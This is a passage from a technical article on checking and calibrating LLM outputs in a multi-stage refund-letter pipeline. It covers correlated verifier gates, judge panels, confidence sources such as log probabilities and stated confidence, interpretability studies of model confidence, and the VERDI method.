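A new context doesn't give the checker knowledge it lacks, so the checker should have outside evidence wherever possible. That evidence has to settle the question. In a small test, Jin and colleagues asked models to check statements about where something was in an image. Giving the models the coordinate they needed raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 57%. With an accurate but irrelevant coordinate, the share was 44%. For the choice between clauses 4 and 5, a warehouse record of whether the box was open would be much more useful than another copy of the order.

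If there is no such evidence, asking the model a narrower question can help. In a method developed by Jin and colleagues, the model answers the original question again and, if the two answers disagree, turns the disagreement into a specific question about the image. It answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and the result decides whether the original answer stands. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from over 70% to about 40%. But the average of the rates for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones rose only from about 56% to 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

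A different model is usually the better checker because it may not have the same gaps in its knowledge, though models can share gaps. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models selected better answers than either Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.2 did when judging its own candidates. This held on all seven problem sets tested.

The advantage of a second model is sometimes that it rejects fewer correct answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. When it reviewed its own solutions, it caught 85% of the wrong ones but also rejected 35% of the right ones. The reviewer gpt-oss-20b, from another family, caught 56% of the wrong ones and rejected only 2% of the right ones. After one round of revision, accuracy was 58% with self-review and 64%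 with gpt-oss-20b, a difference too small to be conclusive on 100 problems. A third reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, couldn't solve the problems itself and didn't change any final answers, so the second model has to be good enough at the task as well as different from the first.

The shop should measure any checker's false acceptance rate on mistakes that stage 2 made. Planted errors, or errors from another model, can make a self-check look better than it is. Suppose the stage 2 gate accepts 30% of another model's wrong clauses, and the shop uses that figure as the gate's false acceptance rate. If the gate runs on the same model as stage 2 and the lowest odds ratio from the medical tests applied, it would accept about 50% of stage 2's wrong clauses. The accepted clauses would then be 95.6% accurate instead of 97.3%. With the highest ratio, they would be 93.3% accurate, little better than the 92% without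 a gate.

Collecting enough real mistakes takes time. At 92% accuracy, 200 letters yield only about 16 wrong clauses, and a measured false acceptance rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 1,000 letters and 80 wrong clauses, the margin is still about 10 points. The shop can add every wrong clause that employees or customers report to the test set, but it should also have people review a random sample of accepted clauses. Otherwise, the set will leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

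## How much each additional check adds

A gate that accepts 95% of correct clauses and 30% of wrong ones raises stage 2's accuracy from 92% to 97.3%. A second gate with the same error rates could remove two thirds of the remaining errors or almost none of them, depending on whether it accepts the same wrong clauses as the first.

### Independent gates

The calculation is simplest in *odds*, the number of right outputs for every wrong one. Out of 1,000 clauses, stage 2 gets 920 right and 80 wrong, so its odds are 11.5. The gate multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.30, or 3.17. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves that each further gate multiplies them again if the gates' errors are independent. This means that, among wrong outputs, knowing one gate's verdict doesn't help to predict another's, and likewise among right ones. With the same error rates at every gate,

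odds after k gates = starting odds × (T / F)ᵏ

where T is again the share of right outputs that a gate accepts and F the share of wrong ones. For stage 2, accuracy would be 99.1% after two gates and 99.7% after three. The three gates would also reject 131 of the 920 right clauses between them.

In Aksu's example, the gates accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and five of them raise accuracy from 55% to 99.9%. Aksu estimates that a majority vote among sampled answers would need about 1,400 samples to reach the same accuracy.

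Three calls that give the same model the same letter and policy are unlikely to be independent. Aksu also proves that no series of gates that use the same evidence can beat the best possible decision based on that evidence.

### Why later gates catch less

Suppose that 60 of the 80 wrong clauses are obvious mistakes, which a gate accepts 10% of the time, and the other 20 are convincing ones, which it accepts 90% of the time. The first gate accepts 6 obvious mistakes and 18 convincing ones, which is 24 of 80, or 30%, as before. Three quarters of the errors that reach the second gate are convincing, so it accepts 70% of the errors it receives. The third gate accepts 87%. The acceptance rate rises, even though the gates are equally good, because each gate receives only the errors that passed all the earlier ones.

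Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. Each wrong output has its own chance α of passing a gate, and the same α applies at every gate. It therefore passes k gates with probability αᵏ. If the gates never reject a right output,

odds after k gates = starting odds / average of αᵏ

If α is the same for every error, this reduces to Aksu's rule. Otherwise, the average of αᵏ shrinks more slowly than the kth power of the average α, so assuming independence overstates how well every gate after the first works.

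How much better depends on the correlation between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong output. It is 0 if α never varies, and 1 if every error either always passes or never does. Han calculates an example with a starting accuracy of 50%, an average false acceptance rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.3, assuming that α follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The last column follows from the same formula:

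| Gates | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy at correlation 0.3 | Share of remaining errors that the last gate accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 98.2% | 86% |

If the gates were independent, each one would divide the errors by the same factor. In Han's example, once there are many gates, a developer has to double their number to divide the errors by about three. At five gates, a developer who assumes independence underestimates the error rate by a factor of about 20.

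With the same distribution of α and no false rejections, the first stage 2 gate lets through 24 of the 80 wrong clauses. If the gates were independent, about 2 would remain after three gates, or 0.2% of the accepted clauses. At a correlation of 0.3, nearly 8 remain, or 0.8%. At that correlation, the second gate removes about 12 wrong clauses and the third fewer than 5, although each costs as much to run as the first.

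### Errors that no gate catches

Some errors may pass every time. If the model always misreads an exception in the policy, repeating the check won't catch the error. Han shows that such errors put a ceiling on accuracy. If 8 of stage 2's 80 wrong clauses always pass, accuracy can't exceed 920 / 928, or 99.1%, however many gates the shop adds. If the starting accuracy were 50% and one tenth of the errors still always passed, the ceiling would be 91%.

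The ceiling applies only to a particular kind of gate. A program that looks up the exception in a table might catch all eight errors at once, even if it is worse than the model at everything else.

### When more gates do harm

When an output must pass every check, an extra check can only add rejections, as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out, and it will reject some correct outputs. Accuracy among the accepted outputs falls if the extra check rejects a larger share of the correct outputs than of the incorrect ones.

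Han gives an example in which gates accept right answers 67% of the time on average and wrong ones 30% of the time. Accuracy among accepted answers rises from 50% to 69.0% after one gate and 78.7% after five, but falls to 62.3% after 20. If the gates' errors were independent, it would be nearly 100% by then. In this example, right answers that almost always pass are rarer than wrong answers that almost always pass, so enough gates will reject most of the right answers while still accepting the most convincing wrong ones.

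The refund shop is unlikely to reach the point where adding gates no longer raises accuracy. If every correct clause has the same 5% chance of being rejected at each gate, and the wrong ones behave as in Han's table, accuracy rises until about the 31st gate. Long before that, the gates would reject too many correct clauses, since five gates already reject 23% of them.

If every check rejects the same correct clauses, additional checks do less damage, because the first check has already rejected those clauses. Some evidence suggests that false rejections cluster. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that models had written to check the work of AI agents. Between 88% and 96% of each model's false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case for their task, whether correct or not. Such a program needs repair, and adding another check after it is useless.

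*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the error rate for a program that retries until every gate accepts, assuming independent attempts. False rejections raise this rate because each time the gates reject a right answer, the next attempt may produce a wrong one that passes. Han's suggestion that, with retries, false rejections add calls but don't reduce accuracy therefore seems too optimistic.

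A majority vote among checks avoids the steady loss of right answers, but it can lower the highest accuracy possible. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that this happens when extra votes increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Real model judges met this condition on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

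### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

The shop can estimate the correlation by running its gate twice on clauses that it knows to be wrong. As with the false acceptance rate, the errors have to be stage 2's own. The gate also needs some randomness in its output, or the second verdict will simply repeat the first. Suppose the gate accepts 12 of the 80 wrong clauses both times, 24 once and 44 never. It has accepted 48 of 160 times, so the average false acceptance rate m₁ is 0.30. The share accepted both times, m₂, is 12 / 80, or 0.15. Han's estimate is

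correlation = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁)) = (0.15 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.29

If the verdicts had been independent, the gate would have accepted only about 7 clauses twice. But with only 80 errors, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.06 to 0.51. The shop could reasonably conclude that the verdicts are correlated, but not how strongly.

Two verdicts also can't determine what happens after the second gate. Suppose about 11% of errors always pass and each of the others passes 21% of the time. The average and correlation are both still 0.3, as in Han's table, and two gates again give 86.7%. But five gates give 89.7% instead of 95.3%, and no number of gates can exceed 89.8%.

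More verdicts on each error make a ceiling easier to detect, but it is still hard. Han simulated two cases, one in which a tenth of the errors passed 100% of the time and one in which a tenth passed 97% of the time. The first has a ceiling of 91% and the second has none. The data from the two cases looked almost the same with five verdicts per error, but clearly differed with 50.

Chen (2026) similarly proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that two groups of question-answering models can have the same individual accuracies and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all of them are wrong at once. All 67 models in the paper failed on the same 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems tested, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

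Han tested the estimation method only on synthetic data, with 4,000 cases per experiment. With two verdicts per case, the method estimated a correlation of 0.27 when the true value was 0.30. With eight verdicts per case, it predicted 95.4% accuracy after five gates, and the true accuracy was 95.3%. These tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that real checkers meet those assumptions.

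The main assumption is that each output has a single hidden chance of passing, which accounts for everything the gates have in common. This is plausible when the gates are repeated calls to one model. If they were a code check, a model and a person, each gate would need a separate chance of passing for each output, because a clause the model misjudges may be easy for the person.

### Measurements on real checkers

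As far as Han knew in July 2026, no one had yet measured the correlation between serial gates on a real pair of writer and checker. Several measurements of related quantities mostly support the same conclusion.

The best known comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation r between two judges' errors was 0.39. For n judges, the number of independent votes that would give an equally stable result is

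n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

By this formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

Effective votes describe a majority vote. For a series of gates, the 319 items on which all nine judges agreed are more relevant. A single judge was right about 68% of the time on average, and the unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. If the judges had erred independently, the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time instead of 9.1%.

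Kohli found that the panel had between 1.9 and 2.5 effective votes on two more sets of sentences, on a test of preferences between responses, and with several variations of the prompt. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, which could make the judges look more dependent on each other than they would on clear cases, but the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

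Choosing models from different companies helped little. The three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different companies, and a panel with the best judge from each family was worth 1.9 votes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which examined 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Upgrading both the writer and the checker could therefore make their remaining errors more similar.

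Using a different type of model doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. On Jev's most confident errors, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the judges' errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to another judge raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

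Repeating one checker gives small gains too. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations by the same model raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

A checker may also make the same error on each retry. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had a rule-based checker mark eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics problems. Its errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. Xin warns that part of this correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others.

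The most direct test of requiring every check to pass used mathematical proofs. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini check 300 competition proofs, first whole, then in halves, then in quarters, and rejected a proof if any of up to seven checks found an error. A single check of the whole proof accepted 92% of the correct proofs and, judging by the reported combined score, about 32% of the flawed ones. The full procedure accepted 86% and 16%. Passing the single check therefore multiplied the odds that a proof was correct by 2.8, and passing the full procedure multiplied them by 5.4. Adding a second check of the whole proof, with errors independent of the first's, would have multiplied them by 8.

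Some of the correct proofs that the checks rejected may not have been correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of GPT-5's apparent false rejections and found that nine were for a critical error the human graders had missed, nine were for minor errors, and only two were baseless. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless. A team that measures false rejections should review a few of them before concluding that the check is at fault.

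The refund shop needs to know a second gate's false acceptance rate on the wrong clauses that the first gate let through. This rate accounts for any correlation between the gates, and it can be used to compare gates of different kinds. If a second model call accepts 70% of those clauses and a comparison with the warehouse record accepts 40%, the comparison is the better second gate, even if it catches fewer wrong clauses overall. But 1,000 letters yield only about 24 such clauses, so the estimated rate would be rough.

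## How a stage's confidence figure is produced

A gate only accepts or rejects an output. If it accepts clause 5 for both the lamp letter and a much stranger one, the shop can't see that the second choice was a close call. With a confidence figure for each output, the shop can send the doubtful ones to a person and let the rest through.

### Six sources of a figure

The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a second call, in which the model is given the question and its own full response and asked for a number from 0 to 100. The model can also write the number right after its answer, which saves the extra call.

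A stage's confidence figure can be computed from log probabilities, without asking the model how confident it is. The model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one, and some interfaces return the logarithm of the chosen token's probability. If stage 2 writes "5" with a log probability of −0.05, that token's probability was e^−0.05, or about 0.95. For an answer of several tokens, developers often take the geometric mean of the probabilities, so that a long answer doesn't score lower just for being long. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 get √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

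A developer can combine these two ideas by asking the model whether its answer is true or false and reading the probability it assigns to "True" instead of the word it writes. The same word can exist as several tokens, for example with and without a leading space, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each word's variants, then divides the total for "True" by the total for both words. If the totals are 0.72 for "True" and 0.24 for "False", the confidence figure is 0.72 / 0.96 = 0.75.

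The same method makes a stated figure less coarse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a scale of single digits, where 9 stands for 90% to 100%, and averages the midpoints of all ten bands, weighted by the probability of each digit. A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5 gets 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88, whereas the written digit alone would give 0.95.

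A stage's confidence figure can come from agreement between samples, which works with any model. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) suggests drawing, say, 20 answers and using the share that match. If 17 of 20 runs pick clause 5, that answer's figure is 0.85. But a mistake the model makes in every run gets a figure of 1.

A program can also check a stage's written reasoning for warning signs, such as hedging words or a step that contradicts the conclusion. Finally, a developer can train a scorer, a small classifier that learns from outputs already marked right or wrong. Its input can be text or the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while processing each token. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) describes a scorer that uses both reasoning and activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.878 on three sets of mathematics problems, while the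 stated confidence of GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.58 to 0.69. The scorer had an advantage because its training problems came from one of the three sets.

### What commercial interfaces return

The methods need different kinds of access to the model, as *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) sets out for several of them:

| Source | Extra calls | What it needs | Available for closed commercial models? |
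|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | None or one | Text | Yes |
| Log probability | None | Token probabilities | Some |
| Probability of "True" | One | Token probabilities | Some |
| Agreement between samples | Several to dozens | Text | Yes |
| Features of the reasoning | None | A written analysis | Yes, if the stage writes one |
| Trained scorer | Usually none | Marked outputs, often activations | Only if it works from text |

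Access to token probabilities has become less dependable. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned them, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not. OpenAI still returns them for some GPT models, but *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) notes that GPT-5.4 does so only with reasoning turned off.

Whether log probabilities are available can also depend on which service runs the model. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) had to use Gemini through Google's Vertex AI service because the native Gemini interface didn't return them. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a documented setting for up to 20 alternative tokens on Google's interfaces, but that evidently doesn't guarantee that every model supports it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*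 (2025) tried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and 164 of the 710 that responded returned log probabilities. A developer should therefore test the exact model and service before designing a gate that uses log probabilities.

### When the figures carry little information

An answer's log probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured their token probabilities, changing only the text before each answer. Log probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question, barely better than guessing, and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence for the same answers scored 0.702, so whether it beat log probability depended on the prompt. The shop should take log probabilities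 from the call that wrote the output and not feed the output back through a different prompt.

Even then, the figures may hardly vary. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini give verdicts in JSON on public test sets, at least 99.4% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999. One likely reason is that a log probability measures how predictable a word is given the text before it. Once an analysis points to "no", the word "no" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the analysis is right.

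Stated confidence often clusters in a narrow range too. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Larger models can do the same. In one test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated confidence between 90 and 100 for 123 answers, averaging 98.5, but 82.9% of them were right. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), however, the same model's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Accurate confidence on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence will be accurate on another.

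The wording of the request also affects the confidence figure. Hsiao extended a standard prompt for judging text with a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both verdicts before choosing one. These additions lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error on factual checks from 8.9% to 3.8%. They made models older than the later 2025 releases less accurate, while newer models mostly kept their accuracy. With this prompt, stated confidence also did better than log-probability scoring on subjective ratings for recent GPT models, though not for older ones. Hsiao didn't test tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

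### An assessment that forms after the answer

Researchers have run several experiments on the internals of open models to find out where a stated confidence figure comes from. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and its activations at a token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Researchers can therefore tell whether the model assesses its answer before anyone asks for a confidence figure or only when asked.

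*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contains a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break, instructions to pick one of ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon. The line break comes before the instructions, so any assessment stored there must have formed before the request for a rating.

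They first tried *steering*. They computed a direction associated with high confidence by averaging the activations for 25 answers with the highest ratings and subtracting the average for 25 with the lowest. Adding this direction at the line break raised the stated grade and subtracting it lowered the grade, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first token.

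The researchers then used *patching*. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages to remove the information about what the answer was, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest grade. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer. Restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered nothing. Since most of the confidence didn't return, the line break is probably one of several routes from the answer to the confidence figure.

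Those results don't show whether the line break stores an assessment of the answer or only its content, so Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break activations between questions. Giving a confident answer the activations from an unconfident one lowered its grade, and the reverse swap raised the grade. Swaps between two answers with similar grades had much less effect. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, so the swapped activations must have carried something about confidence.

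In a shorter prompt, they also blocked the final colon from drawing on particular tokens. Blocking the line break changed the stated figure in about 21% of cases, while blocking the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. The model therefore seems to read out a stored assessment without going back to the answer.

The patching and swap results also held for Qwen2.5-7B and for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. In Magistral, overwriting the line break alone didn't change the confidence figure, apparently because the written reasoning contained the same information.

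Log probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained another 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation than log probabilities provide. But the stated grade was less accurate than the answer's average log probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

### Components that inflate the figure

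A model could assess its answer and still report more confidence than that assessment supports. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They replaced wrong answers with correct ones and kept the cases in which the model's preference for high confidence figures over low ones then fell sharply. By comparing the two versions, they traced which components raised the figure when the model rated its own mistake.

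A small number of components, mainly in the middle and late layers, produced most of the preference for high confidence figures. In Qwen2.5-3B, eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for the two other sets. Removing 3,000 of the model's 527,743 internal connections eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference. Qwen2.5-7B had a similar set of components.

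These components responded to the presence of the model's own answer, not to whether it was true. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with a different plausible wrong answer, the preference for high figures fell by 7.7 points on their scale, almost as much as the 8.5-point fall with the correct answer. The effect resembles the preference that Jin and colleagues found when models checked medical answers they had written themselves.

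Weakening the ten components reduced Qwen2.5-3B's expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111, and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. The researchers didn't measure AUROC, so the confidence figures may have fallen without separating right answers from wrong ones any better. Ordinary fitting of the stated figures to observed accuracy did better than weakening the components in all four comparisons, and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

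### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence figure leaves out. They measured how often Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each answered a question correctly in 50 attempts, and trained a simple formula to predict that rate from the model's activations before it started to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.

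Miao and Ungar then trained another formula to predict the model's stated confidence. Each formula corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The *cosine similarity* of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the two formulas' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the direction that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that predicted stated confidence. They conclude that the model has useful information about its accuracy but fails to express it.

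The relationship got worse when one prompt asked the model both to solve the problem and to rate itself. With a different way of calculating the directions, their similarity was as high as +0.26 when the model only gave a rating and as low as −0.63 when it did both. The paper calls this "reasoning contamination" and recommends separate calls for solving and rating.

That name is broader than the experiment supports. The combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the measurements came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result is a reason not to ask for an advance rating and a solution in the same prompt, but it doesn't show that a stage gives a worse figure if it reasons, answers and then rates the answer.

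### Do the three accounts conflict?

The three studies seem to disagree about whether a stated figure has much to do with being right. They also measured different things:

| Study | Models | What the model rated |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5-7B, Magistral Small 24B | An answer it had given |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B | An answer it had given, mainly wrong ones |
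| Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Whether it could solve a problem |

If the model forms its assessment from the answer, as the swap and blocking experiments suggest, then Miao and Ungar measured too early to find it. Their result concerns a forecast made before the answer, so it doesn't rule out an assessment made afterwards.

The other two accounts can also both be true. Zhao and colleagues chose cases in which the model overrated its own mistakes. In cases where the correct answer had raised the figure, they found a set of components that included none of the original top ten. A model could therefore form a partly informative assessment and then push the figure upwards. The stated confidence would then be too high but still rank answers better than chance. This combination is plausible, but nobody has yet traced both processes in the same run.

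There is disagreement about what the stored assessment measures. In a later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate the answer, and then decide in a separate step whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence generally predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models without reasoning, which included GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, stated confidence had an AUROC for correctness between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for log probability.

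Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with log probability. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. The extra information in the earlier Gemma experiments may therefore mostly concern whether the model will stand by its answer. That fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues better than it fits the idea of a richer evaluation of correctness. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the gap between the scores of two possible answers behaved like a measure of the evidence for the choice, which supports the other half of the contrast.

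A given model's overconfidence also varies. Qwen2.5-7B, which appears in all three studies, had an ECE of 0.06 on trivia questions when it rated its confidence with ten named grades, and 0.647 on questions about often obscure facts when it used a scale from 0 to 99. The models studied are also much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, and outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on closed models. For the refund shop, it's safest for stage 2 to pick the clause before it gives a confidence figure. Even then, a high figure may mean little more than that the model would pick the same clause again.

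### VERDI: confidence from one call's written checks

The shop can avoid relying on a single stated number if the model writes down how it reached its verdict. Qi and colleagues, who work at the job site Indeed, developed VERDI for models that judge whether a text agrees with its source. The model does three sub-checks in one call. It lists the claims in the text, looks for evidence for each claim and labels the claim as verified, fabricated or not found, and then combines the labels into a verdict. The shop can't put gates between the sub-checks because they are all part of a single output.

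These sub-checks produced more accurate verdicts than a general question, such as whether the claims were accurate. With GPT-4.1-mini and 476 outputs that people had marked, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 89.2% for skill relevance, from 80.5% to 88.1% for the accuracy of claims about a job seeker, from 96.2% to 98.7% for the presence of such claims, and from 95.8% to 96.0% for overpromising.

On two other questions, stricter sub-checks lowered measured accuracy, from 95.6% to 82.1% and from 100% to 91.4%. Qi and colleagues attribute the drops to outdated human labels, and a review confirmed 67 such labels. But the drops amount to about 105 verdicts, so outdated labels may not explain all of the loss.

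After the call, a program calculates three signals from the written analysis:

- *Step-verdict alignment* is the share of steps whose own conclusion agrees with the final verdict.
- *Claim-level margin* is the share of claims on the majority side.
- *Evidence grounding* is the share of quoted text that actually occurs in the source, weighted by length.

Suppose a checker reviews the choice of clause 4 for the lamp. It confirms that the policy contains clause 4 and that 14 days is within the limit, but finds that the box has been opened and rejects the clause. Only one of the three steps supports the rejection, so alignment is 0.33 and the margin is 0.67. If every quotation is real, grounding is 1. Alignment is low even though the rejection is correct, because one failed condition is enough to reject a clause. The paper's own example has the same structure but gives an alignment of 0.67, where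 the definition would give 0.33.

VERDI adds four simpler features: the length of the analysis and the counts of hedging words, negations and quotations. A logistic regression then combines all seven features into a probability, using weights learned from verdicts that people have marked. VERDI is therefore a trained scorer that needs only text and several hundred marked examples.

On three public test sets, VERDI's AUROC with GPT-4.1-mini was 0.717 for news summaries, 0.737 for claims about Wikipedia articles and 0.910 for scientific claims. Log probability's AUROC was 0.371, 0.523 and 0.511 on the same sets. A method that samples five reasoning paths did worse than VERDI on the two sets where Qi and colleagues tried it, and cost five times as much. VERDI's AUROC was 0.66 to 0.80 with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.56 to 0.70 with three Qwen3.5 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters.

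The results on Indeed's own data were less one-sided. These are the AUROCs for five of its questions, all with GPT-4.1-mini:

| Question for the judge | Log probability | Stated confidence | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there claims about the job seeker? | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Are those claims accurate? | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Are the job details accurate? | 0.706 | not measured | 0.915 |
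| Are the skills relevant? | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Is the text free of overpromising? | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

VERDI did best where the judge had to compare facts with a source, and did worse than guessing on overpromising. Judging exaggeration doesn't produce a list of claims with evidence for each, so there is little for the signals to measure. The judge was also right 96% of the time on this question, which leaves only about 19 errors to learn from. Part of the problem was that the program used keywords to find each step's conclusion. When a small language model with 33 million parameters found the conclusions instead, the AUROC of alignment alone rose from 0.504 to 0.673.

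The three signals contribute less than their prominence in the paper suggests. On Indeed's data, adding them to the four simple features slightly lowered the score, from 0.843 to 0.832. On the Wikipedia claims, adding them raised it from 0.690 to 0.750. Qi and colleagues also report that the simple features didn't carry over to other kinds of text.

A person who reviews the least certain verdicts can catch most of the errors. With GPT-5.4-mini, VERDI flagged 17% to 23% of verdicts on three factual questions, and these contained 71% to 88% of the errors. For job details, the judge was right 83.7% of the time overall and 97.1% of the time on the verdicts that VERDI didn't flag. These figures use the best threshold for each question, so results on new cases may be somewhat worse.

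In the errors that remain, the reasoning is consistent but wrong. On the Wikipedia claims, 59% of errors had an alignment of at least 0.8. If the refund checker misreads the letter and concludes that the box was closed, every later step may agree with clause 4, and neither the alignment nor the margin will reveal the mistake.

VERDI would suit the shop's first two stages, where the checker can compare the order facts with the letter and the clause with the policy. The reply to the customer is more like the overpromising question, so the shop would do better to use code to compare the amount in the reply with stage 3's result, and to try stated confidence for the tone.

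## Calibrating confidence at each stage

A raw confidence figure, whatever its source, seldom matches how often the stage is right. The shop can correct the figures by comparing them with outputs that people have marked as right or wrong. It has to do this separately for each stage, and again whenever it changes a prompt or a model.

### Marking real outputs

The marked outputs should come from real runs, and each mark should apply to the stage's own output, not the final reply, because a wrong step can still lead to a right answer. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, found this in 60 of 879 school mathematics problems. The shop should draw its sample at random from all outputs. If it uses only the cases that employees already review, it will have few marks for the outputs the model was most confident about.

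When errors are rare, a few wrong marks can distort the result. Mavi and colleagues had GPT-5 mark the outputs, and a manual review found the marks more than 96% accurate. If a marker with a 4% error rate judged stage 2's clauses, 92% of which are right, about a third of the clauses it marked wrong would be right. A person should therefore recheck at least the outputs marked wrong.

### Fitting a correction

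Suppose people mark 1,000 clauses from stage 2, and the shop uses half of them to fit a correction and the other half to test it. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model stated only two levels of confidence. The first half looks like this:

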